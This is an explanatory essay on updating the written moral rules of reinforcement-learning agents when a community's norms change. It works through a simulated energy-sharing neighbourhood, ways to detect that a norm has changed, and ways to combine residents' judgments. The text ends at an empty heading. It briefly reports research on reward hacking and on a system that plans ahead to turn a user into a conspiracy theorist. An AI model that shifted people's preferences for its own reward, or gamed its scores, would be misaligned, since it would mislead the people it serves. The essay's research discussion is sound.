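# Revising the moral rules of learning agents as social norms change

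## Background: agents that learn from explicit moral rules

Some software agents learn how to behave from moral rules that people write and can later edit. Suppose a neighbourhood shares a limited supply of electricity, and each building has such an agent to manage its energy. The designers wrote a rule favouring equal comfort for all households, and the agents learned to share accordingly. The residents have since come to think that homes with medical equipment should come first when power is short. A norm is a standard of conduct that a community accepts and expects its members to follow. The residents' norm has changed, but the agents still act on the old one. Normative drift is a change in norms over time that leaves an agent's written rules out of date.

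Both the written rules and the agents' policy, the learned mapping from situations to actions, now have to change. The rules need a priority for medical need, because under the equality rule an agent that gives way to a neighbour with a ventilator may score worse for doing so. Editing the rules does not by itself change the policy, because the agents never read the text. After every action in training, each agent received a number computed from the rules and adjusted its behaviour to raise that number. It retains estimates of which actions score well, all learned under the old rules. Retraining the agents without editing the rules would only reinforce equal sharing.

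### What a learning agent stores

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high scores. At each step the learning agent, or learner, observes a state, which is a description of its situation, such as the hour and the amount of energy available. It then takes an action, for example drawing some energy from the shared supply, and receives a reward, a number that rates the action. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* that the reward indicates how satisfactory the action was but not which action would have been correct. The learner therefore has to find better actions by trying many of them in many situations.

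A reward covers only the present step. Storing energy at noon may earn little at noon and a good deal in the evening, when supplies run low. Many algorithms therefore keep a Q-value for each pair of state and action, an estimate of what the action is worth in the long run, counting the situations it leads to. In the classic method, Q-learning, these estimates sit in a table, and the learner revises an entry after each experience:

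Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The last term is the highest stored estimate for any action a′ in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count.

The first term on the right preserves part of the estimate learned under the old norm. Suppose a learner values drawing its full amount in the early evening at 0.8, and the revised rules now reward that action with 0.2. With α at 0.1, and ignoring future rewards, one more trial lowers the estimate to 0.74. It takes seven trials to get below 0.5, for just one action in one situation. The learner must also try the action that the new norm favours, which may have a low estimate because the old rules penalised it.

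### Hand-written rules, learned behaviour and hybrids

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical considerations into machines, have long disagreed about where those considerations should come from. One option is for programmers to write them by hand. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes one version of this, the rule-based governor, which checks each planned action against a list of rules and allows or blocks it. When norms change, someone edits the list, and the system applies the new rules from its next decision. Chaput and colleagues argue that such systems cannot adapt to a shift in the ethical consensus because their knowledge is fixed. This is fair if they mean that the systems do not adapt by themselves, but a person with access to the rules can change them in an afternoon.

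The greater difficulty is writing the rules. The designer has to foresee the situations an agent will face and decide what it should do when two rules conflict. Chaput and colleagues give the example of a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military site. Writing rules is even harder when actions involve quantities. An agent that chooses how much energy to consume and how much to buy, each from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours in steps of one, already has about a million possible actions.

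Designers can avoid that work by having agents learn their behaviour from data. GenEth, a system by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, derives a logical formula from ethicists' decisions on sample cases. Wu and Lin instead add a term to an agent's reward that compares its behaviour with average human behaviour, taken from a dataset. Chaput and colleagues expect that if norms change, people would probably have to collect new data and retrain these agents from scratch. To know what behaviour to expect, a regulator would have to go through the dataset.

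Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, take a more favourable view of learned behaviour and list continuous adaptation to changing preferences among its advantages. The two assessments are compatible, because a learner can follow a changing norm as long as someone keeps supplying fresh feedback, whereas a dataset collected once does not change. Tennant and colleagues also list drawbacks, including the lack of guarantees and the risk of reward hacking, where an agent earns high scores through behaviour nobody intended.

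They arrange the field on a continuum from hand-coded rules to fully learned behaviour, and find most popular techniques near the ends. Training language models on human feedback is at the learned end. Hybrids, in the middle, combine a learning mechanism with explicitly stated principles. When norms change, developers must edit the principles and train the hybrid further, but they don't need to collect new examples. Some systems called hybrids instead place a layer of rules on top of a finished agent. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) argue in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques* that such a layer constrains the agent without teaching it anything.

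Few researchers had taken up changing norms when this work began. Nallur compared ten implementations of machine ethics, as they stood in 2020, on seven criteria. One was continuous learning, which he included because "all social mores are subject to change". Only one implementation met that criterion, a 2015 theoretical proposal by Stuart Armstrong, for which Nallur recorded neither a user study nor a simulation. Armstrong proposed a formula meant to remove an agent's incentives to resist or seek changes to its values. Another of the ten, a reinforcement learner by Abel and colleagues, did not meet the criterion, so using a learning algorithm was evidently not enough. Nallur did not think the gap was urgent, since most systems were not in use long enough for it to matter, but he expected it to cause problems when the same system moved between communities. Zhong, Song and colleagues have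 since surveyed the field again in *Computational Machine Ethics*, using their own taxonomy.

### Judging agents and learning agents

In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) proposed a system with two sets of programs, judging agents and learning agents. Each judging agent is assigned one moral value, a general concern such as affordability, and has its own moral rules, which state explicitly which actions support or violate that value in which situations. Together, the judging agents form the system's judgment module. The learning agents act in the environment and receive only rewards, which the system computes by converting the judging agents' verdicts into numbers and averaging them.

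In each cycle, every learner observes its situation and acts. The judging agents receive the learner's observations and action, and assess the action under their rules. The learner then gets its reward, updates its estimates and acts again. Human designers watch the outcome, and if they dislike it, they correct the rules, never the learner directly. Chaput and colleagues defend this indirect approach by arguing that people find it hard to specify the right action for every situation, especially when values conflict, but easier to identify what is unacceptable in a given situation. The designers also need to judge only the present step. The learner uses its Q-values to work out whether a poorly rated action now is worth taking for a better position later.

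The 2021 paper claims three benefits for separating the judging agents from the learning agents. One is that people can update each independently, so changing a rule does not require building a new learner. This is true of the software, but a new rule does not affect behaviour until the learners have adapted to it. The experiments offer some support for this benefit, since learners adjusted when the researchers added or removed judging agents during a run.

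Chaput and colleagues also claim that the judging agents can serve as accessible proxies for people without technical training, including regulators and other stakeholders (anyone affected by the system's behaviour or answerable for it). A typical rule in the implementation says, in effect, "giving away a quantity of energy supports this value if the quantity is above zero", which is plainer than a reward formula. But they state that they did not evaluate intelligibility in their experiments. No resident or regulator tried to read the rules or predict what agents trained on them would do, so this benefit remains an untested motivation for the design.

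The last claimed benefit is richer feedback, because several judging agents can assess the same behaviour from different points of view. Using several agents also makes revision more local, since designers can add a judging agent when a community takes up a new concern and remove one without changing the others. However, some of the richness is lost because the learner receives an average, from which it cannot tell which value an action violated.

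The design has drawbacks that a purely rule-based system avoids. Formal methods can prove that a hand-written planner will stay within its rules, but Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs are harder to obtain for learning agents. The judgments also require a lot of data about what each building does. Chaput and colleagues assumed that this data was freely available to the judging agents, and they note that this intrudes on privacy.

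### The simulated neighbourhood

Chaput and colleagues tested the design on a simulated smart grid, an electricity network that coordinates the behaviour of everyone connected to it. A local source, such as a hydroelectric plant, supplies the neighbourhood. Each building also produces a little energy, for instance from solar panels, and stores it in a private battery. Buildings can also buy and sell electricity through the national grid, which draws on more polluting sources.

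The buildings are households, offices and schools, each with one learning agent. The smaller version has 20 households, 5 offices and 1 school; the larger has 80, 19 and 1. Chaput and colleagues took the hourly energy needs over a full year from public consumption data for buildings in Anchorage, so that the agents had to cope with seasonal changes. They gave each type of building a curve for calculating comfort from the share of its need that it meets. A household that needs 1,007 watts and consumes 806, about 80 per cent, has a comfort of 0.99 out of 1, while a school that meets the same share of its much larger need has 0.89.

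At every step a learner receives eleven numbers. Eight describe the neighbourhood and are the same for all:

- the hour and the energy available;
- how equal the buildings' comforts are, the median comfort, and the proportion of buildings far below that median;
- the energy wasted, the energy consumed in excess of the supply, and the degree of independence from the national grid.

The other three are private: the state of the building's battery, its comfort at the previous step, and its gains or losses from trading. The learner then chooses six quantities: how much to consume from the shared supply, consume from its battery, store, give to the neighbours, buy from the national grid, and sell to the grid.

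Chaput and colleagues use four moral values, each with its own judging agent. They took the values from research on the acceptability of energy systems, where they express policymakers' viewpoint, and reworded them for citizens who take part in the grid. Under *security of supply*, an action is moral if it improves the building's own comfort. Under *affordability*, an action is immoral if it costs too much for the budget the user has set. *Inclusiveness* favours actions that make comfort more equal across buildings, and *environmental sustainability* favours actions that limit exchanges with the national grid.

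In a shortage, no action satisfies all four. A household that consumes what it needs serves its own security of supply but leaves less for others, which conflicts with inclusiveness. If it consumes less, it supports inclusiveness but undermines its own security of supply. Buying the difference from outside conflicts with sustainability and perhaps affordability. The researchers set the available energy so that most steps involve such a conflict, and left a surplus in a few steps so that the agents could learn to build reserves.

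The designers would have to add information to the state before a rule could put medical equipment first, as some residents want. None of the eleven numbers records who has such equipment, and the judging agents in these experiments work from the same observations as the learners. The agents also never face an outage, which is what a home with a ventilator has most reason to fear. When buildings draw more than the local supply, the simulated system automatically buys the excess from the national grid.

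### Co-construction, and who changed the rules

The design separates judging from learning, which is meant to allow co-construction, in which people repeatedly revise the rules after seeing what the agents do, and the agents adapt to the revised rules. In a doctoral thesis on the same design, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, Chaput (2022) defines co-construction more broadly, to cover any two agents, human or artificial, that learn from each other and improve through interaction. For example, people might try different preferences in the simulation, see how these affect the neighbourhood, and reconsider what they want.

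In the published work, the learners adjust to the judging agents, but nobody revised a rule in response to what the learners did. Chaput says there was no time to "fully embrace" co-construction, so it was not an objective of the thesis. In the experiments of Chaput and colleagues on changing rules, the judging agents switched on or off one at a time, at steps fixed beforehand, over runs of 10,000 steps. Chaput and colleagues also changed the reward formula at a fixed point when they tested their learning algorithms. A fixed schedule is a sensible way to measure whether a learner can adapt, since it holds everything else steady, but it leaves out how a community's norms come to change and whether the people who edit the rules have understood the change correctly.

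Chaput describes the researchers as "almighty" designers who chose the values and rules without consulting users or other stakeholders, and argues that a real deployment would require discussing those choices with the people concerned. In the thesis's closing chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput says the work is a proof of concept that is not yet suited to real-world use, and calls for field experiments to find out whether people would judge the agents' decisions to be right.

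## Establishing that a norm has changed and that the rules should follow

Outside an experiment, norms do not change on a schedule. The people who run the agents notice a drop in survey approval or a growing number of complaints, and have to decide whether to edit the rules. To decide well, they need to find out whether the norm has really changed, whether the agents helped change it, and whether the rules should change too.

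### Other explanations for an apparent change

If residents increasingly object to the rule that favours equal comfort, they may have changed their minds about what is right. But their objections may have other explanations, some of which call for a different remedy.

The rule may have been badly written from the start. Perhaps residents always thought that homes with ventilators should come first, but the designers never asked and nobody noticed until the first serious shortage. The designers should still edit the rule, but in this case they are correcting a mistake, so they should also check what else they missed. Objections that begin with the first shortage suggest a bad rule, while objections that grow after several shortages without trouble suggest that the norm has changed.

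Circumstances may also have changed while the norm stayed the same. If many households install electric heating, the designers' curve for household comfort may rate a cold home as comfortable. Residents who complain about this still accept equal comfort as the standard, and the designers should update the curve.

Finally, different people may have answered the question. This is easy to overlook, because nothing in the headline figures reveals it.

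### What surveys, complaints and overrides can show

Say that approval of the rule falls from 62% in one survey to 55% in the next. Two random samples will differ somewhat even if opinion has not moved, so an analyst compares the fall with the variation to expect from sampling:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents, and p the approval rate in the combined samples, 58.5%. With 200 respondents per survey, z is about 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. With 2,000 respondents per survey, z is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times.

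The smaller surveys are compatible with anything from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 3, so they do not show that opinion stayed the same. The analyst would need about 770 respondents in each survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a seven-point fall at the usual 5% significance level. The simulated neighbourhood has only 20 or 80 households, so it makes more sense to ask everyone, which removes the sampling error. Among 80 households, seven points is five or six households, few enough for someone to talk to them.

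Even in a large sample, a change in who answers can look like a change in opinion. Suppose 70% of homeowners and 40% of tenants approve of the rule, and neither figure changes. If homeowners make up 73% of the first sample and 50% of the second, overall approval falls from 62% to 55%, and with 2,000 respondents in each sample, z is still about 4.5. Interviewing the same people again, or comparing owners with owners and tenants with tenants, would show that nobody had changed their mind. The fall would still matter if the community itself had gained tenants, because its norms can change when its membership does.

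A norm depends on what people expect of one another as well as what they approve of. A resident may favour medical priority but keep acting as though equal sharing were expected, because they believe the neighbours would resent medical priority. Surveys should therefore cover both what people approve of and what they think others expect. Designers also have to ask separately what residents want in place of the old rule, since a fall in approval for that rule doesn't show what they would prefer.

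Between surveys, evidence comes from complaints and from overrides, which are residents' manual corrections of an agent's choices. Both come mainly from people who are unhappy and have the time and confidence to object, so their number is a poor guide to how widely others share the objection. They are more useful for dating a change and for finding the situations that provoke it. Counting them per shortage is better than counting them per month, because a winter with many shortages will raise the monthly total even if views are stable. A household that overrides its agent to leave power for a neighbour with a ventilator gives something up, so its override is better evidence of a norm than one made to draw more power, which may only show that the household wants more.

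### Inferring norms from conduct

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learning method on the same idea, that people reveal a norm when they act against their own apparent interest. They tested it in a simulated game where agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and a duty to pay whoever cleans the river. A newcomer watches them and tries to work out the norms.

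1. The newcomer starts with 68 candidate rules, which the researchers generated by combining features of the game with numerical thresholds. Each rule is a prohibition or an obligation. One obligation, for example, requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty. Every candidate starts with a probability of 0.05.
2. For each candidate, the newcomer predicts what an agent that wanted apples but obeyed that rule would do. It computes a Q-value for each available action, with a penalty for violations, and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q). Better actions are then more likely, but none is certain.
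3. The newcomer compares these predictions with what the others do and applies Bayes' rule: P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) · P(rule). Rules that made the observed action likely gain probability, and the others lose it.
4. When a rule's probability reaches 0.95, the newcomer starts to obey it.

Suppose a newcomer sees an experienced agent walk past an apple on someone else's land. The newcomer would expect this 60% of the time if a rule forbade taking the apple, and 30% otherwise. The observation therefore doubles the odds that the rule exists, raising its probability from 0.05 to about 0.10. After nine such observations in a row, the probability would exceed 0.95.

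In the experiments, the newcomer had learned 83% of the five practised norms on average after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that methods without a model of other agents' planning require. But the newcomer also accepted many rules that nobody was following, and only 32% of the rules it had accepted were practised norms. Some of the extra rules were harmless duplicates, such as the same duty with a higher dirt threshold, but others were mistakes. For instance, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because it never saw them do so. It never saw this because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty.

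The method also missed a norm that was hard to satisfy. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it, and often failed. The newcomer's confidence in this duty averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps, because the newcomer tended to take the failures as a sign that no such duty existed. A priority for medical equipment could go undetected for similar reasons. It applies only during shortages and near certain homes, so there is little conduct to observe, and a household may fail to comply because it has no power to spare.

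A community can stop following a norm even though no one has rejected it. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one when it died with a newcomer who did not know the norms. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded, and lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. Each newcomer had only one other agent in the same role to learn from. The agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, so they abandoned long tasks halfway. An observer who saw only the final generation might conclude that the community had rejected the obligations.

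Oldenburg and Tan did not change the norms during a run, so their experiments do not show how quickly the method would detect a change. It would probably be slow, because their use of Bayes' rule gives old observations as much weight as recent ones. After years of compliance, it would take many violations to lower the belief that a norm is still in force. Anyone using the method to detect drift would need to discount older evidence, or run the inference separately on each period and compare the results.

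A language model that infers norms from conduct can also learn false rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer run by a small language model into a group that debates exam questions. The members answer "No response" unless the newcomer follows a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with the invented word "brimble". With only a memory of past debates, the newcomer largely failed to learn the norms, even when a frontier model replaced the small one. Adding separate components for inferring norms helped, but their success varied widely with the kind of norm and the model. When the members also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied these along with the norm, and kept copying them even when Wynn and colleagues penalised it for doing so. Wynn and colleagues chose arbitrary norms so that the models could not know them from training.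 A model might do better with norms about sharing electricity, but then it would be hard to tell whether it had observed the norm in this community or remembered it from elsewhere.

Punishment is better evidence of a norm than habit is, but it does not show whether the norm has a purpose. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to gather berries, including one kind that poisoned them after a delay. In some groups, agents could earn rewards by punishing anyone who ate the poisonous berry. In others, they could also earn rewards by punishing anyone who ate a certain harmless berry. The two taboos look the same to an agent that has not worked out what causes the poisoning. The pointless taboo even helped in the middle stages of training, because it gave agents more practice at enforcement. So a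 community may firmly enforce a rule that protects nobody, and dropping that rule may still do harm.

People also do not always act as they think they should. Chaput and colleagues make this objection to systems that learn ethics from average human behaviour, noting that people sometimes drive too fast or act out of spite. A rise in speeding does not by itself show that drivers now approve of it.

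### Sudden change and committed minorities

Norms can shift too abruptly for a yearly survey to follow. Centola, Becker and colleagues showed this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They put participants into online groups of 20 to 30 people and showed them a picture of a face. Participants met in pairs, proposed names for the face, and earned money when their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. The new name took over when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, but not when they made up a smaller share.

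The experiment supports the idea of a threshold, but designers can't build a fixed value of a quarter into a monitoring system. The participants had no moral attachment to any name and gained only from matching. In the researchers' model, the threshold also depends on how many past encounters people take into account. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021), participants weighed the benefit of abandoning a norm against the penalty for standing out. A model based on those benefits and penalties correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them. This happened even when groups could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

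People can therefore keep following a norm that most of them would gladly give up, which is another reason to ask residents privately what they approve of. It also makes sense to survey more often when a committed minority is growing. If 20 of 80 households start giving way to medical equipment, the rest may follow before the next annual survey, or they may never follow.

### Whether the agents helped cause the change

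If residents came to accept a practice because their agents accustomed them to it, their approval is weaker evidence that the rules are right. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a more general example, in which people who interact widely with AI systems may gradually become more willing to let those systems act on their own.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has one reward function, but this model has one for each "cognitive state" θ a person could be in, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action changes both the outside situation and the person's cognitive state, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) for the same action can therefore change as the person does.

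In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing more of them at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he initially did not want it to.

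Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Judging everything by Bob's final view leaves the system free to shape that view. Using his initial view protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Asking him again may not help, since he will say that he wants more. The most cautious option permits a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only policy that meets this test is doing nothing.

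The model does not determine which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome, and educational assistants and therapy chatbots exist partly to change people. If the neighbourhood's agents showed residents how a shortage affects homes with ventilators, and the residents changed their minds, the agents would have influenced them, but by telling them something relevant and true.

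The agents in the neighbourhood have less incentive to manipulate people than Bob's system does. Their reward comes from written rules, so they gain nothing when residents come to like their behaviour. That would change if designers replaced the rules with satisfaction ratings. But agents can influence people without an incentive to do so. After years of equal sharing, residents may see it as natural and oppose a medical priority they would once have supported.

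Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference between how preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed had it done nothing, so testing for it requires a comparison. One could survey similar neighbourhoods with and without agents, or introduce agents to neighbourhoods at different times and see whether opinion shifts each time they arrive. These comparisons are imperfect because neighbourhoods differ, but with approval figures from only one neighbourhood, one cannot separate the agents' influence from the effects of other events.

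### Feedback and lock-in

A system's influence on people becomes harder to undo when the system also learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop in language models. It defines lock-in as a set of beliefs or values becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

Their formal model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all estimating an unknown quantity. The people take their own noisy measurements and also hear the system's estimate, which draws on everyone's beliefs. They treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice. The system weights people's beliefs by λ₁, and people weight the system's beliefs by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value.

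Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of a shared belief by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the true value. When it is above 1, the weight grows exponentially and overwhelms the new measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 in both directions push the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

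The model applies only loosely to norms, because residents cannot measure whether equal sharing is right, but the problem of double counting carries over. If designers write a rule, let the agents act on it for years, and then cite residents' approval as independent support, they may be counting the rule's own influence as evidence for it.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents that consulted an "authority". The same small language model ran the agents and the authority. The authority received only the agents' opinions, which it summarised. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme of the scale. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions.

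The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in real use. They analysed WildChat, a year-long record of about 838,000 conversations between some 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also tested more specifically whether the trend turned downward when a new model version replaced an old one. On the main measure, it did at all three replacements in the data, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

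Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also captures which subjects people raise with a chatbot, and that is quite different from what they expect of their neighbours. The study gives designers a reason to check for feedback, but not an estimate of how strong it will be.

### Whether the change deserves to be followed

Even if the new norm is real and the agents had no part in it, designers still have to decide whether the rules should adopt it. The main argument for adopting it is that residents have to live with the agents' decisions, and designers have no better claim than they do to decide what is right. Agents that keep to an outdated norm impose the views of whoever wrote the rules. Norms also help people cooperate. In the apple game, agents gathered more and ruined fewer fields when the experienced agents followed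 the norms, although some individual norms made little difference.

A system that lags behind may also slow people down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people and personal AI assistants whose values change together. An assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it at a rate λ. It pulls the user towards that estimate with a strength α. Experience meanwhile pulls the user, at a rate w, towards E, the values that would work best in present conditions. If those conditions drift at a steady speed v, and one leaves out random change and the influence of other people, the equations imply a constant lag:

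E − V = (v / w)(1 + α / λ)

Without the assistant, the lag would be v / w. The assistant makes it five times as large when α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05. People in the model also keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them, even when both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that adaptive alignment may be preferable to fixed alignment, but this conclusion is partly built into the model, because E is defined as what serves people best. They also say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting a social process can be a moral necessity.

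The central objection to following accepted norms is that a community can become crueller. If residents came to agree that households behind on their bills should lose power first, an agent that tracks accepted norms would carry this out efficiently, including in homes with small children. The approval of most residents would not make it right.

The best reply is that designers who refuse to follow the community must rely on their own moral judgment, which may be no better. If earlier generations could have made their rules permanent, they would have made many of their prejudices permanent too. This is a good argument against freezing the rules, but it does not show that the community's acceptance is enough to justify changing them. Designers can still ask what reasons residents give, who bears the burden, and whether those people had a say. These considerations favor the medical priority,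 under which most households give up a little comfort so that a few can stay alive, but they count against the rule about unpaid bills, which falls hardest on people who are already short of money.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that a system which merely follows current values tends to reinforce them, so they looked for a way to anticipate moral change. They collected historical texts from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models on each century's texts, to stand in for the people of that time. They set systems three tasks: matching each century's values as they changed, predicting the values of later centuries, and interacting with the simulated people without holding back their moral development. They described each model's values with 19 numbers and scored systems by the similarity between those numbers.

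Researchers compared retraining a system on each new century's preferences with projecting the trend forward and training the system on the forecast. Neither approach was clearly better. The result depended on whether they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a model to predict people's ratings, or direct preference optimisation, which skips that step. On the prediction task, with reinforcement learning, the best forecasting system scored 29.5, against 23.3 for the best system retrained only on current preferences. With direct preference optimisation, the best forecasting system scored slightly lower, at 31.3 against 31.7. The simpler of the two forecasting methods did not have the best score on any task.

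Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive. The texts are almost entirely in English, and the historical models reflected the values of their centuries only weakly. A more serious problem with using the scores to decide what deserves to be followed is that they measure progress as closeness to later centuries. If a society had become crueller, a system that anticipated this would have scored well. The lock-in study and the model by Tomašev and colleagues later examined the feedback between people and systems, but neither offers a test for telling moral progress from decline.

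Another proposal is to fix a small core of rules and let the rest follow the community. In the neighbourhood, the core might forbid cutting off power that someone needs to survive, or excluding a household because of who lives there. Priorities among comfort, cost and sustainability would stay open to revision. No agent could then use the rule about unpaid bills to cut off power to a ventilator, however popular that rule became. The averaged reward in the simulated neighbourhood would not enforce the core strongly enough, because a learner could offset a bad score on one value with good scores on the others.

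The best objection is that people disagree most about what belongs in the core and who should write it. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in judging a system by one privileged set of preferences, which works only if someone has chosen the right set. A core can also contain mistakes. If the designers had put equal comfort in the core, residents could never have introduced the medical priority. Defenders can answer that the core only has to be harder to change than the other rules. Changing it might require a larger majority, a longer wait, and the consent of those it protects. A seven-point fall in one small survey could then justify reconsidering how the rules weigh comfort against cost, but not taking power away from a ventilator.

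## Collecting stakeholders' judgments and settling their disagreements

Residents who agree that the old rule is wrong may still disagree about what should replace it. One might want priority for any home with medical equipment, another only for homes with life support, and a third might prefer to buy those homes bigger batteries. The designers have to decide whom to ask and how to turn conflicting answers into rules that the judging agents can apply together.

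### Who can be given a say

In the energy experiments, the researchers wrote every rule themselves. This is the fastest option, and designers know what the judging agents can observe and how a rule will affect the reward. But they are less likely to know which machines a patient can do without for an hour. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* acknowledges that AI experts often lack knowledge of the application and of moral philosophy. The wider discussion it recommends would take time, because the participants would first have to explain their key choices to one another.

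Domain experts, such as nurses and grid engineers, can supply the missing facts. But a nurse who knows how long a ventilator's battery lasts has no special authority to decide how much comfort the neighbours should give up. Users have a better claim to decide that because they would be the ones giving it up, though they also have interests to protect and may not turn up to meetings. Regulators can say what the law requires and have the authority to enforce it, but they may take months to answer and have little to say about choices the law leaves open.

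A random sample of the public can include people who would never volunteer, which gives the result more legitimacy, but many of them know little about the system. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked Americans to propose principles for a chatbot. After data problems in a pilot study, they screened out people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends. The answers became more usable, but chatbots may also affect the people they excluded.

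A random sample can also miss the few people with the most at stake. If three homes out of 80 have a ventilator, a sample of 20 households has about a 40% chance of missing all three. Designers should approach those homes directly.

Residents can state rules in ordinary language. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that reads sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus". The system records the behaviour, its context and, separately, how acceptable and how common the behaviour is.

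The system combines testimony using Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a source leave part of its belief unassigned. Suppose one resident's testimony puts 0.6 on "giving way to a ventilator is obligatory", another's puts 0.6 on "giving way is impermissible", and each leaves 0.4 unassigned. The system multiplies the beliefs for each pair of answers, discards the contradictory pair and rescales the rest to sum to 1. This gives 0.375 to each view and leaves 0.25 unassigned. If nobody had testified, all the belief would be unassigned, so designers can tell a divided community from one they know nothing about.

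However, this calculation treats residents as independent witnesses to a single fact. That may suit a machine that is learning an existing norm, but it is a poor way to decide what the norm should be. If 48 of 80 households testified for the obligation and 32 against, with the same weights, the combined belief in the obligation would exceed 99.999%, which would barely reflect the 40% who disagreed.

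### Why majority voting can produce contradictory rules

Voting keeps the size of the minority visible, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose three residents vote on two premises and the conclusion that follows from them:

| | There is a medical need | Medical need justifies a larger share | This home may take a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
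| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's judgments are consistent. Ben thinks that medical need does not justify a larger share, and Chloe doubts that this home has such a need. But most residents accept each premise, and most reject the conclusion, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. If the designers entered all three majority judgments as rules, the judging agents could derive both that the home may take a larger share and that it may not.

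One remedy is to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. The home then gets its larger share, although two of the three residents opposed it. Because the residents have adopted a general rule, the judging agents can apply it to the next home as well. The designers can also ask different people about different premises, leaving the medical facts to a nurse and the principle to the residents. But voters can gain by lying about a premise. If Ben falsely denies the medical need, that premise loses by two votes to one, and he gets the outcome he wants.

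Voting only on the conclusion respects what most residents want for this home, but it gives the judging agents no reason they can apply elsewhere. A designer might also mistake the result for a rejection of medical priority, which two of the three residents support.

The residents could also discuss the question further. Chloe's objection concerns a fact, so a doctor's letter might settle it. She would then accept both premises and the conclusion, and the majority's views would be consistent, with Ben outvoted. Ben objects on principle, and discussion may not change his mind. Long discussions also favour people who have free evenings and like speaking in public.

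Designers can prevent this particular contradiction by requiring more than two-thirds support for each statement, including a statement that denies the larger share. If three statements pass this threshold, fewer than a third of people reject each one, so at least one person must accept all three. A consistent person could not do that if the statements contradicted one another. With four linked statements, the threshold rises to three-quarters. Thresholds this high can leave questions undecided, and none of the statements in the example would pass.

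Voting on premises is usually the better starting point for a system that needs general rules, as long as someone checks what the rules imply before adopting them. If residents find that a rule gives an unacceptable answer in a particular case, they have to decide whether to change the rule or their view of the case.

### Working from cases to principles and back

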